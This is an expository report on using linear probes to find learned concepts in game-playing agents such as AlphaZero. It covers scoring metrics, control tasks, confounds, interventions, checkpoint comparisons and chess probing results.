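# Probing game-playing agents for concepts learned during training

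## What does it mean to look for a concept inside a game-playing agent?

Concept probing tests what information a neural network has extracted from its input. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as whether a chess player still has both bishops, and records the numbers that the network computes internally for many inputs. The researcher then fits a very simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the property from those numbers. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the property can be recovered from the network's internal numbers. Training software usually saves copies of a network as it learns, so probing each copy shows roughly when the property became recoverable.

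Game-playing agents are good subjects partly because some of them learned without any human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by the AI company DeepMind, improved only by playing against itself, and DeepMind (2017) presented this as an escape from the limits of human knowledge. It also leaves a gap. Nobody gave the program a list of skills to learn, so nobody has a list of skills to test, and an agent of this kind may have abilities for which no test exists. Its win rate is a poor substitute. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, point out that AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, was exceptionally strong at Go and yet seemed unable to follow a ladder to its end. (A ladder is a long forced chase across the board.)

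Researchers also probe game-playing agents to find out whether a network can learn human concepts without human examples. Earlier work had found human-like concepts in networks that classify pictures, but people had labelled those pictures, so the concepts may have come from the labels. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to study AlphaZero because it had never seen a human game, so any human chess concept they found in it would have come from the game itself. Someone must name each property before a probe can look for it, but a program can then check hundreds of properties in every layer and every saved copy of the network, without anyone composing a special game situation for each.

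### The agent and how it learns

In this report, an agent is a neural network that chooses actions in a game, with or without the help of a search procedure. The network receives the game situation as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, determine how each layer does this computation. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. In the AlphaZero chess network that McGrath and colleagues studied, the input describes the current position and the seven before it. Twenty blocks of layers process this input in turn, and each block produces 16,384 activations, or 256 for each square of the board.

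Two outputs come at the end. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move. The value output is a number that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Reinforcement learning sets the agent's parameters. The agent acts, the game returns numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the agent's expected total reward. In chess, the only reward is the result of the game. The agent also needs opponents. In self-play, these are copies of itself, which start out playing almost at random and improve as it does. Some agents train in a larger group. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents together as teammates and opponents in the video game Capture the Flag.

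AlphaZero searches ahead before each move instead of playing directly from its policy output. Chess programs have looked ahead since the 1950s. The older ones tried to examine every move, because a harmless-looking one might hide a deep attack (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, samples instead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in AlphaZero. The search runs many simulations from the current position, each following one line of play. At every step it favours moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in the averages of the moves that led there. After the last simulation (McGrath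 and colleagues ran 800 per move), the search turns its visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, and the agent picks its move from those.

Those search probabilities then become the lesson. For each position from a self-play game, training reduces the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the value output, $z$ the actual result of the game, $p$ the policy output and $\theta$ the parameters. The first term shrinks as the value output approaches the result. The last one, scaled by a constant $k$, only discourages large parameters. The middle term does the interesting work, because it is smallest when the policy output equals the search probabilities. Suppose the policy gives a certain knight move 20%, but 600 of the 800 simulations go down that move. The target is now 75%, and training pushes the policy towards it. The next time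 a similar position comes up, the network favours the knight move before any search has begun, and the new search starts from a better guess and can go further.

So the policy learns to imitate the result of its own search. This makes it harder to say what "the agent" can do, because it may show a skill only with search for a while before the network learns it, and a probe reads only the network.

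A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. McGrath and colleagues trained their network for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every thousand. Each step was a small adjustment to the parameters, computed from 4,096 positions.

### Concepts and linear probes

"Concept" has a narrow meaning in this work. McGrath and colleagues define it as any function, chosen by the researcher, that assigns a number to each network input. A yes/no example is

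$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the player to move has both bishops in position } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A numerical example is the difference in piece count, which is −2 if the player to move has 12 pieces and the opponent has 14. The bishop-pair function above only marks whether both bishops are present. A human player's idea of the bishop pair includes much more, for instance that two bishops tend to be worth most on an open board.

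A concept can describe the past or future as well as what is visible now. Jaderberg and colleagues labelled moments of play with about 200 yes/no features, including whether the agent had seen its teammate recently and whether it would soon be in the opponent's base. Concepts can also have more than two values. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and used concepts that sort each square of the grid into one of five classes. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a network that imitates chess players of different strengths, still uses yes/no concepts. It has 172 of them, each a fixed rule that labels a board position.

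A linear probe predicts the concept from a weighted sum of activations:

$$\hat{c}(x) = w^{\top} h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations in one layer for situation $x$, $w$ is a list of weights, one per activation, and $b$ is a constant. For a yes/no concept, the probe applies the function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ to the sum and treats the result, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability of "yes". For a concept with several classes, it computes one such sum per class and picks the class with the largest sum.

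Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the errors small on a set of labelled situations. In the chess study, these were up to 100,000 positions from human games, and a penalty on large weights pushed most of the probe's 16,384 weights to zero. The probe was then scored on positions outside that set. The agent's own weights stay frozen throughout, so fitting the probe doesn't change the agent.

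Probes are kept simple so that we can learn something about the network when they succeed. Everything about a chess position is already in the input, and no layer can add information that was not there. A sufficiently elaborate probe could compute the bishop pair, or a forced mate, from the raw board with no help from the network. Layers can, however, rearrange information into a form that a simple calculation can pick up. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of an image file. The code holds more information, but only the picture would help somebody standing in front of the lion. When a complicated probe succeeds, it is unclear what one has learned about the network, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to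 Learn a "World Model"?*.

Because a linear probe is simple, it can miss information that is present in some other form, and small changes in how the concept is defined can determine whether the probe finds it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy in one middle layer rose to 99%. The first result alone would have suggested that the network tracked the board poorly.

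Alain and Bengio named the linear classifier probe. They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the idea to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and other properties from numerical representations of words. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, then let users define concepts by example. To capture "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and a linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two groups. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary is the "concept activation vector". Unlike a probe, their method also measures how much the network's score for "zebra" changes when the activations move a little in that direction. McGrath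 and colleagues adopted the linear classifier for chess.

### How to score a probe

Studies of game-playing agents report four different scores, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

For numerical concepts the usual score is the coefficient of determination, $r^2$:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_i$ is the true value in situation $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ the average true value. Take four positions in which the true difference in piece count is 2, 0, −2 and 0, and let the probe predict 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Every prediction is off by half a piece, so the squared errors add up to 1. The true values average 0, and their squared distances from that average add up to 8. The score is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0.

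For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They then rescaled accuracy to twice its value minus one, which puts these concepts on the same scale as the numerical ones. Guessing scores 0, perfect accuracy scores 1, and a score of 0.5 means 75% accuracy, not chance.

Jaderberg and colleagues report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" situation than to a randomly chosen "no" situation. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no", and a probe cannot raise it just by favoring the more common answer.

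Bush and colleagues faced a severe form of that last problem. On most Sokoban boards, the agent never pushes a box off the majority of squares, so the correct label for those squares is "never". If 90 of 100 squares are labelled "never" and the other ten are split among four directions, a probe that always answers "never" is useless but 90% accurate. Its score is much lower on macro F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for all classes, however rare they are. The F1 for a class is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the fraction of the probe's answers for that class that are right, and recall $R$ is the fraction of the class's true members that the probe finds. This probe's F1 is about 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each direction, so its macro F1 is about 0.19.

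### Decodable, used, displayed

Jaderberg and colleagues define knowledge as accurate prediction from the agent's internal state, so by their definition an agent "knows" a concept when a probe for it scores well. The word "knows" covers three separate claims, and evidence for one can leave the others unsettled.

The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, in situations that were not in the probe's training data, better than a stated baseline such as the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on robot-control networks, distinguishes two versions of this claim. A probe may work only on situations like those in its training data, or it may keep working, without retraining, after someone deliberately changes the part of the input that the concept depends on.

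A stronger claim is that the agent uses the information, meaning that it affects what later layers compute and which move the agent makes. Decodability does not guarantee this. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a layer's activations have two parts, the concept is encoded only in the first, and the rest of the network takes only the second as input. A probe would find the concept, but removing it would not change the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language networks can incidentally encode linguistic properties that their main task does not require. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

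To show that an agent uses a concept, researchers need to intervene by changing its activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected if it uses the concept. Li and colleagues cite a well-known case in which a network that writes product reviews one character at a time had a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote favourable text when experimenters held that neuron at one and unfavourable text when they held it at zero. A clean intervention is harder to design in chess. McGrath and colleagues warn that altered activations may be unlike any that arise in play, and that the network may then respond incoherently.

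The last claim is that an agent displays a skill, meaning that it acts as the concept requires when the situation calls for it. The usual evidence is a behavioural test. Lovering and colleagues tested agents on Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite edges. They composed positions that the agent wins only if it finds the replies a given concept prescribes. They say that success is necessary but does not by itself establish that the agent has the concept. An agent can pass even if the concept cannot be decoded from its internals. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table, and in an agent like AlphaZero, the search may find a move that the network alone would miss.

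A network may carry information about a concept without using it, a possibility that Lovering and colleagues raise themselves. If so, they go too far when they describe failure on the language-model tests that inspired their own as good evidence that the concept is not represented. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) allow for a state that is relevant to the agent's goals and easy to decode but plays no part in its behaviour. They add that people disagree about whether to call such a state a "representation".

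## What does a high probe score prove?

A probe may be right 95% of the time because the network represents the concept. It may also be right because it learned to compute the concept during its own training, because the raw input already reveals the concept, or because it detects another property that usually accompanies the concept. Each explanation needs its own check. Most of these checks come from research on language networks, and some must be changed to work for games.

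### The probe may learn the concept itself

Even a linear probe has some ability to learn a concept from its labelled examples without relying much on the agent's network, and a probe that is itself a small neural network has far more. Researchers call this ability the probe's capacity.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the problem. They probed ELMo, a language network, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then built a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores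 90% on a concept and 75% on the control has a selectivity of 15 points.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it got 92.8% of the random tags right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. When they cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell where the accuracy came from. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the concept is missing.

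Subtracting the control score assumes that the score is due entirely to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the same paper had suggested high selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support the objection. The same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from its second. Some layers evidently make it easier to identify the word, so selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe.

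Control tasks are harder to design for games. A probe can memorise a word's tag because the word recurs thousands of times, but a whole chess position rarely recurs. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond single words. McGrath and colleagues instead gave each position a random number as its "concept". No probe, whatever its capacity, can predict these numbers for new positions. A good score would therefore reveal a fault in the procedure, but we can't use a bad score to judge how much the real probe has memorised. Shuffled labels have the same limitation. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes on a yes/no task scored between 49.8% and 50.2%. Lovering and colleagues devised a more demanding control that uses shuffled boards, described in the section on Hex.

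Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine two people who both have the activations for a set of positions. Only one of them has the labels, and she must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A yes/no label costs one bit if the receiver has no idea what to expect. If both people share a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the label costs $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits. They don't start with a trained probe, though, so the cost of getting one has to go into the total. In the "online" version, they send the labels in portions and retrain the same probe after each portion:

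$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ the number of portions, $t_i$ the number of labels sent by the end of portion $i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ the probe trained on those labels. The $y$ and $h$ are the labels and activations of portion $i+1$.

For example, two probes might each learn to predict a yes/no concept from 1,000 labelled positions. If the first gives the right answers a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 labels, encoding those 100 labels takes 100 bits and the other 900 take about 137, for a total of 237. If the second does no better than chance until it has seen 500 labels and then matches the first, its total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs five times as many labels to get there.

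In ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer encodes random tags better than grammar. Description length gave the more sensible order, with a shorter description for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). They tried ten probe designs on this layer, and accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of them, but description length never did. McGrath and colleagues list measuring description length among possible improvements to their own probes.

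Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argue against restricting the probe, on the grounds that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a network holds about a property. That is reasonable if we want to know the total amount of information. But when a fixed rule computes the concept from the board, we know that amount before we start.

### The input may already give the answer

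The data processing inequality is the theorem behind the point that no layer can add information. For a concept $c$ that depends on a position $x$, and activations $h$ that the network computes from $x$, it gives

$$I(c; h) \le I(c; x)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A probe score therefore measures how easily a probe of a certain kind can read the concept, and it means little until we know how easily the same kind of probe could read it elsewhere.

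The obvious baseline for a probe is the raw input. Li and colleagues say a network has *learned* a representation only if no equally simple function can get the same information from the input. They apply this test to the finding that language networks contain linear maps of where places are. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so the finding doesn't yet show that the networks worked the map out. Chess has a plainer example. McGrath and colleagues could predict each player's piece count from the input, and from every layer at every point in training, so a near-perfect score for that concept is no evidence of learning.

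An untrained network of the same design is a better control than the raw input. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384, so a probe on a layer has more than twice as many weights. Even with random parameters, a layer combines the input in thousands of new ways, and some of them will happen to be useful. Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word inputs, and a linear probe on them identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. The layers differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 points for the untrained layers and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained ones.

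Studies of training can use the network before training as a control. Probes on this untrained network may score well above chance. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study of a language model, linear probes on an untrained network had a median accuracy of 65.3% on one set of activations and 80.2% on another, where guessing would have given 50%. If a probe for a concept has 80% accuracy late in training, that accuracy may have risen a lot since the start of training or not at all.

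### A correlated property may explain the score

A probe uses whatever predicts the label. Players who still have both bishops tend to be at an earlier stage of the game, with more pieces on the board, so a probe could do better than chance on the bishop pair by detecting the number of pieces. Testing on new positions doesn't remove this confounding, as McGrath and colleagues point out, because the correlation holds there too.

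One check is to measure how accurate the suspected shortcut is without the network. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained a probe to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. The probe scored 93%, compared with 66.9% for always giving the more common answer and 84.7% for a baseline that looked only at the last word before the verb. That one word was therefore enough to get about two thirds of the probe's improvement over always giving the more common answer.

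Another check is to test the probe where the shortcut fails. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, wrote pairs of sentences whose moral character depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The probe was trained on three types of pairs and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of their telltale words. It still worked, so it could not have been relying on those words alone. In chess, one might train a bishop-pair probe on crowded boards and test it on endgames.

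The cleanest check would compare positions that differ only in the concept being probed, but the rules of a game often make that impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen. Suppose White's queen stands between White's king and a black rook, and the rook can capture the queen. A researcher could remove the threat to the queen by moving it out of the rook's line of attack, but then the rook would attack the king and White would be in check. Taking the rook off the board avoids the check but changes the balance of pieces and much else.

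### A low score does not prove absence

A linear probe can fail because the network encodes the concept non-linearly. The survey by Lee and colleagues cites language networks in which the days of the week lie on a circle. A linear probe cannot number the days from one to seven by their positions on that circle, because a weighted sum that rises along one half must fall along the other. The positions still identify the days. Researchers can check for this problem by also training a more flexible probe, with a control for its extra capacity. *Refit the Probe* did this for networks trained on simple sequence tasks. In one layer where the linear probe scored only 0.560, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the poor result was not caused by using a linear probe.

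The method of fitting can also hide a concept. For numerical concepts, McGrath and colleagues chose the probe's weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^{\top}h(x_n) + b - c(x_n)\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_i |w_i| + |b|\right)$$

The first part is the average squared error over $N$ positions. The second is a sparsity penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, which adds to the loss for every nonzero weight. The probe keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty prevents overfitting, but it makes concepts that the network spreads over the board harder to detect. McGrath and colleagues imagine a layer with one activation per square, which is positive if the opponent's queen is on that square and the agent can capture it. The probe would keep weights for the squares where queens are often captured and drop the rest, so it would miss captures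 on unusual squares even though the layer represents them perfectly. They suspect that this is partly why concepts about pawns, the most numerous pieces, often scored badly.

The same penalty can make a network appear to learn something that was always easy to read. The difference in piece count is an exact weighted sum of the input, with a weight of +1 for each of the player's pieces and −1 for each of the opponent's, so an unpenalised linear probe could read it from the raw board without error. The penalised probe could predict it only after training had reduced the number of activations needed, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers encode the difference compactly. This probe could easily predict the individual piece counts all along, probably because they vary much more from position to position, so the same errors lower $r^2$ less.

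Some low probe scores result from how the concept is defined. Several of McGrath and colleagues' concepts are formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose "threats" score combines which threats exist with how much each one matters. AlphaZero's network might detect every threat but weigh them differently. A probe for the combined score would then do poorly, and researchers would need separate probes for specific threats to find out why.

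### The score depends on the positions

Belinkov observes that researchers have hardly studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results. The effect can be large. Lee and colleagues mention word representations that, using simple addition and subtraction, solved 75% of the analogy puzzles in one test but fewer than 30% in a bigger one. Li and colleagues allow for "local" models, which hold for only some of the situations a network is given.

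McGrath and colleagues took a fixed set of positions from human games. AlphaZero's own games change as it improves, so probe scores on positions from those games could change even if the network still treated any given position the same way. A fixed set avoids this problem, but human players may rarely reach the positions in which AlphaZero's knowledge matters most.

Balancing the examples also affects what a score means. Suppose a concept is true in 1% of positions, and a probe gets 90% of the "yes" cases and 90% of the "no" cases right. Its accuracy on a balanced set is 90%. In 1,000 ordinary positions, it would find nine of the ten true cases but raise 99 false alarms, so only one in twelve of its "yes" answers would be right. The balanced score is a fair way to compare layers or checkpoints, but it doesn't measure how well the probe would detect the concept during a game.

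### Testing whether the network uses the concept

None of these checks shows that the network uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested whether probes can find information that a network doesn't need for its task. It trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, some on ordinary data and others only on past-tense sentences, where tense could not help. In one design, a probe recovered tense with 82.2% accuracy from the network trained on past-tense sentences and 82.4% from the one trained on ordinary data. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. When a similar network used random ones instead, accuracy fell to about 60%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. AlphaZero starts from random parameters, so it inherits no such information, but it may still contain information it doesn't use.

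To find out, researchers intervene on the activations, and the probe's own weights suggest how. To remove the concept, a researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The weighted sum $w^{\top}h'$ is then zero for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. To push the activations towards "yes", the researcher adds a multiple of $w$ instead. The remaining layers run on the altered activations. For comparison, the researcher makes an equally large change in a random direction, which should not shift the agent's choices in the way the concept predicts. Bush and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in Sokoban, described later.

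Results from language networks are mixed. Belinkov describes one study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a network's activations, and the network became better at matching verbs to their subjects. In another, Elazar and colleagues found that removing a grammatical property with a high probe score did not always reduce performance much. They trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated the process with a new probe on what was left. The repetition matters because a network may encode a concept in several directions. If a researcher removes only one and behaviour stays the same, the network may be using another. Removing a single direction is therefore not a test of whether the network needs the concept, as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* puts it.

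Interventions can also produce the unnatural activations that McGrath and colleagues warn about. In AlphaZero, every activation at the end of a block lies between 0 and 15. Subtracting a direction can easily produce negative numbers, which the next block never received in training. If the agent then plays badly, the cause may be the missing concept or the unfamiliar input. A specific, predicted change is much better evidence than general damage, since damaged activations are unlikely to make an agent defend against a threat that isn't there. Unlike a change in the game, an intervention tests whether the later layers respond to these activations, and the probe is still the only reason to think that the activations stand for the concept.

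### Comparing checkpoints

When we probe a series of checkpoints, we also assume that a change in the score reflects learning by the agent. McGrath and colleagues argue that they fit every probe by the same procedure on the same positions, so any change in accuracy must come from a change in the network. That is true, but the network can change in several ways that affect a score. It may start to compute the concept, or it may concentrate information that was already easy to read into a few activations, as with the difference in piece count. Its activations may also make it easier or harder for the probe to memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang found this last effect when they compared ELMo's layers, where the first had higher accuracy but the second had higher selectivity. The same reversal could happen between an early checkpoint and a late one, which is a reason to measure selectivity at each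 checkpoint, as Wang and colleagues did at 19 checkpoints.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, concluded that probes were ineffective for studying how networks learn, because their probe scores stayed fairly stable during training while the network's representations and predictions changed substantially. Recent work has found similarly flat scores in larger models. Reblitz-Richardson probed a language model at 37 checkpoints, a thousand steps apart, for the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences. Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and barely moved for the next 32,000 steps. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, median accuracy was already 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, too high to rank the later ones.

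Reblitz-Richardson's remedy is to add random noise to the activations and record how much it takes to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. The noise level required can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. It is a poor way to compare layers unless corrected for scale, because late-layer activations were about eight times as large as early-layer ones, so the same noise disturbed them less.

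Wang and colleagues object to the assumption itself, which they say nobody has independently validated. They measured how strongly the training objective, predicting the next word, depended on the directions that a probe had found for each of 12 concepts. This dependence first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe score for 11 concepts in the smaller of two models and nine in the larger. But the order varied with how they dated the dependence. When they used the point at which half of its total had accumulated, it came first for only four concepts in each model. Their stronger evidence is that probes went on predicting how common each word is in general, with steady accuracy, long after the models' own predictions had begun to move away from those frequencies. The information was still there for the probes to find, but their scores did not reflect the change in the models' predictions.

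Flat scores are a smaller worry for difficult numerical concepts in chess, where $r^2$ can stay well below 1 and so can still change. The choice of examples matters for all concepts. In Reblitz-Richardson's model, moral content became detectable at step 1,000 when single loaded words revealed it, and at about step 5,000 when the probe had to combine several words. Both steps are correct for the sentences used, but neither is the point when the model learned about morality.

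## Which chess concepts does AlphaZero's network acquire, and when?

The chess study that supplied many of the examples above followed AlphaZero's network from random play to superhuman strength. McGrath and colleagues probed every layer at many points over a million training steps. They compared when concepts became decodable with changes in how the agent evaluated positions, opened games and won them. The 2022 journal version used more training runs than the 2021 preprint and revised some of the timings.

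### The concepts and the positions

One of the two sources of concepts was Stockfish 8, which evaluates a position by adding up several scores. McGrath and colleagues used these scores, and their total, as concepts. Material is the value of the pieces each side has left. Mobility measures how freely those pieces can move, and space measures how much room a side controls. King safety and threats are roughly what their names suggest. Imbalance corrects the material score for particular combinations of pieces. For example, two bishops tend to be worth more than a bishop and a knight.

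McGrath and colleagues wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. Some are simple counts, and others are yes/no questions, such as whether the player to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to the king (one that cannot leave its line without exposing the king to attack).

Every concept is a short program that labels positions automatically. McGrath and colleagues picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, labelled every position in them and removed duplicates. For each numerical concept, they drew 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. The yes/no concepts needed equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples. Rare events provided fewer examples, so some training sets were smaller, the smallest having 50,363 positions.

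Positions were sampled individually rather than by whole game, at random, so two positions from the same game could end up one in the training set and the other in the test set. Such positions may share most of their pieces, which would make the test a little too easy. The effect is probably small for common concepts because there were 100,000 games to draw from. It also can't explain why a score rises during training, since the same positions were used for every checkpoint.

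### How to read a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. For each concept, they plotted the probes' test scores against depth in the network and training time, and called the result a what-when-where plot. The table below has the same layout, with invented scores for an imaginary concept.

| | Step 0 | Step 16,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
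|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Block 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Block 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Block 20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In the last column, the score rises to 0.75 by block 10 and stays there through block 20. The first ten blocks of the trained network have put the concept into a form that a linear probe can read. In the row for block 10, most of the increase comes between 16,000 and 64,000 training steps.

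The top row shows the raw-input control from the previous section, which never changes because training does not alter the input. The first column shows the second control, the untrained network. A concept that scores well in either was easy to read from the start, so only the rise above both can count as learning. The third control, a "concept" made of random numbers, scored zero in every layer at every checkpoint.

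McGrath and colleagues also give a rise in $r^2$ a formal meaning using predictive V-information, which measures how much information is available to an observer limited to certain kinds of calculation. If the observer can use only linear functions, V-information is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best linear function. By this measure, a concept whose best $r^2$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has become three times as accessible to that observer. The study's probes may fall short of the best linear function, though, because of the sparsity penalty.

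### Where in the network the concepts appear

Many of the plots have a similar shape. Probe scores are low for the input and the untrained network, and they stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rise steeply with depth through the early blocks and level off, typically after block 10. With enough training, probes on the middle layers predict many of the concepts accurately, though not perfectly.

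The levelling off owes something to the design of the network. AlphaZero's network is a residual network, in which each block adds its result to whatever it received:

$$h_{d+1} = h_d + f_d(h_d)$$

Here $h_d$ is the list of activations after block $d$, and $f_d$ is the next block's calculation. Because the old activations carry over, a concept that a probe can read after block 10 usually stays readable unless a later block adds something that obscures it. A long flat stretch therefore doesn't mean that the later blocks are working on the concept. McGrath and colleagues conclude that those blocks either select moves or compute things not on their list of concepts, which mostly describes the first half of the network.

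For some concepts, probe accuracy does change in the second half of the network. For example, accuracy at detecting whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move keeps rising all the way through the network. Detecting such a threat in effect requires considering the opponent's possible next moves, so McGrath and colleagues take the result as evidence of one-move planning inside the network, before any tree search.

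Probes predict some other concepts less accurately later in training or in later layers. After about 100,000 training steps, probes on the later layers become worse at predicting Stockfish's material score. Probes can predict imbalance from early layers but not from the output of the last block. For threats, probes match Stockfish's formula more closely during training, then less closely as AlphaZero gets stronger. The network may have come to weigh threats differently from Stockfish, so this decline doesn't necessarily mean that it has lost information about them.

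The bishop pair appears unusually late. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), a study of a different chess network, notes that the plots show this concept most clearly in middle to late layers near the end of training. Yet the bishop pair is easy to compute, because a player's bishops can be counted by summing over the squares of the board, and a player with two bishops nearly always has one on each colour. An unpenalised linear probe could therefore detect the pair almost perfectly from the raw input. As with the difference in piece count, the late appearance probably has more to do with how compactly the network stores the information than with when it first became available.

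### When Black's queen is about to fall

The best probe for Stockfish's total score was the one at block 10 after a million training steps. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of its errors on the 30,000 test positions, or about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange.

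Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen, and White can recapture. White is a queen behind now but will be level after one more move. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for the recapture, because the program keeps searching until the exchange is over and then applies the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange and rely on the network's value output for that position. If the network only counted pieces, it would badly misjudge the position, so training should push it to account for the recapture.

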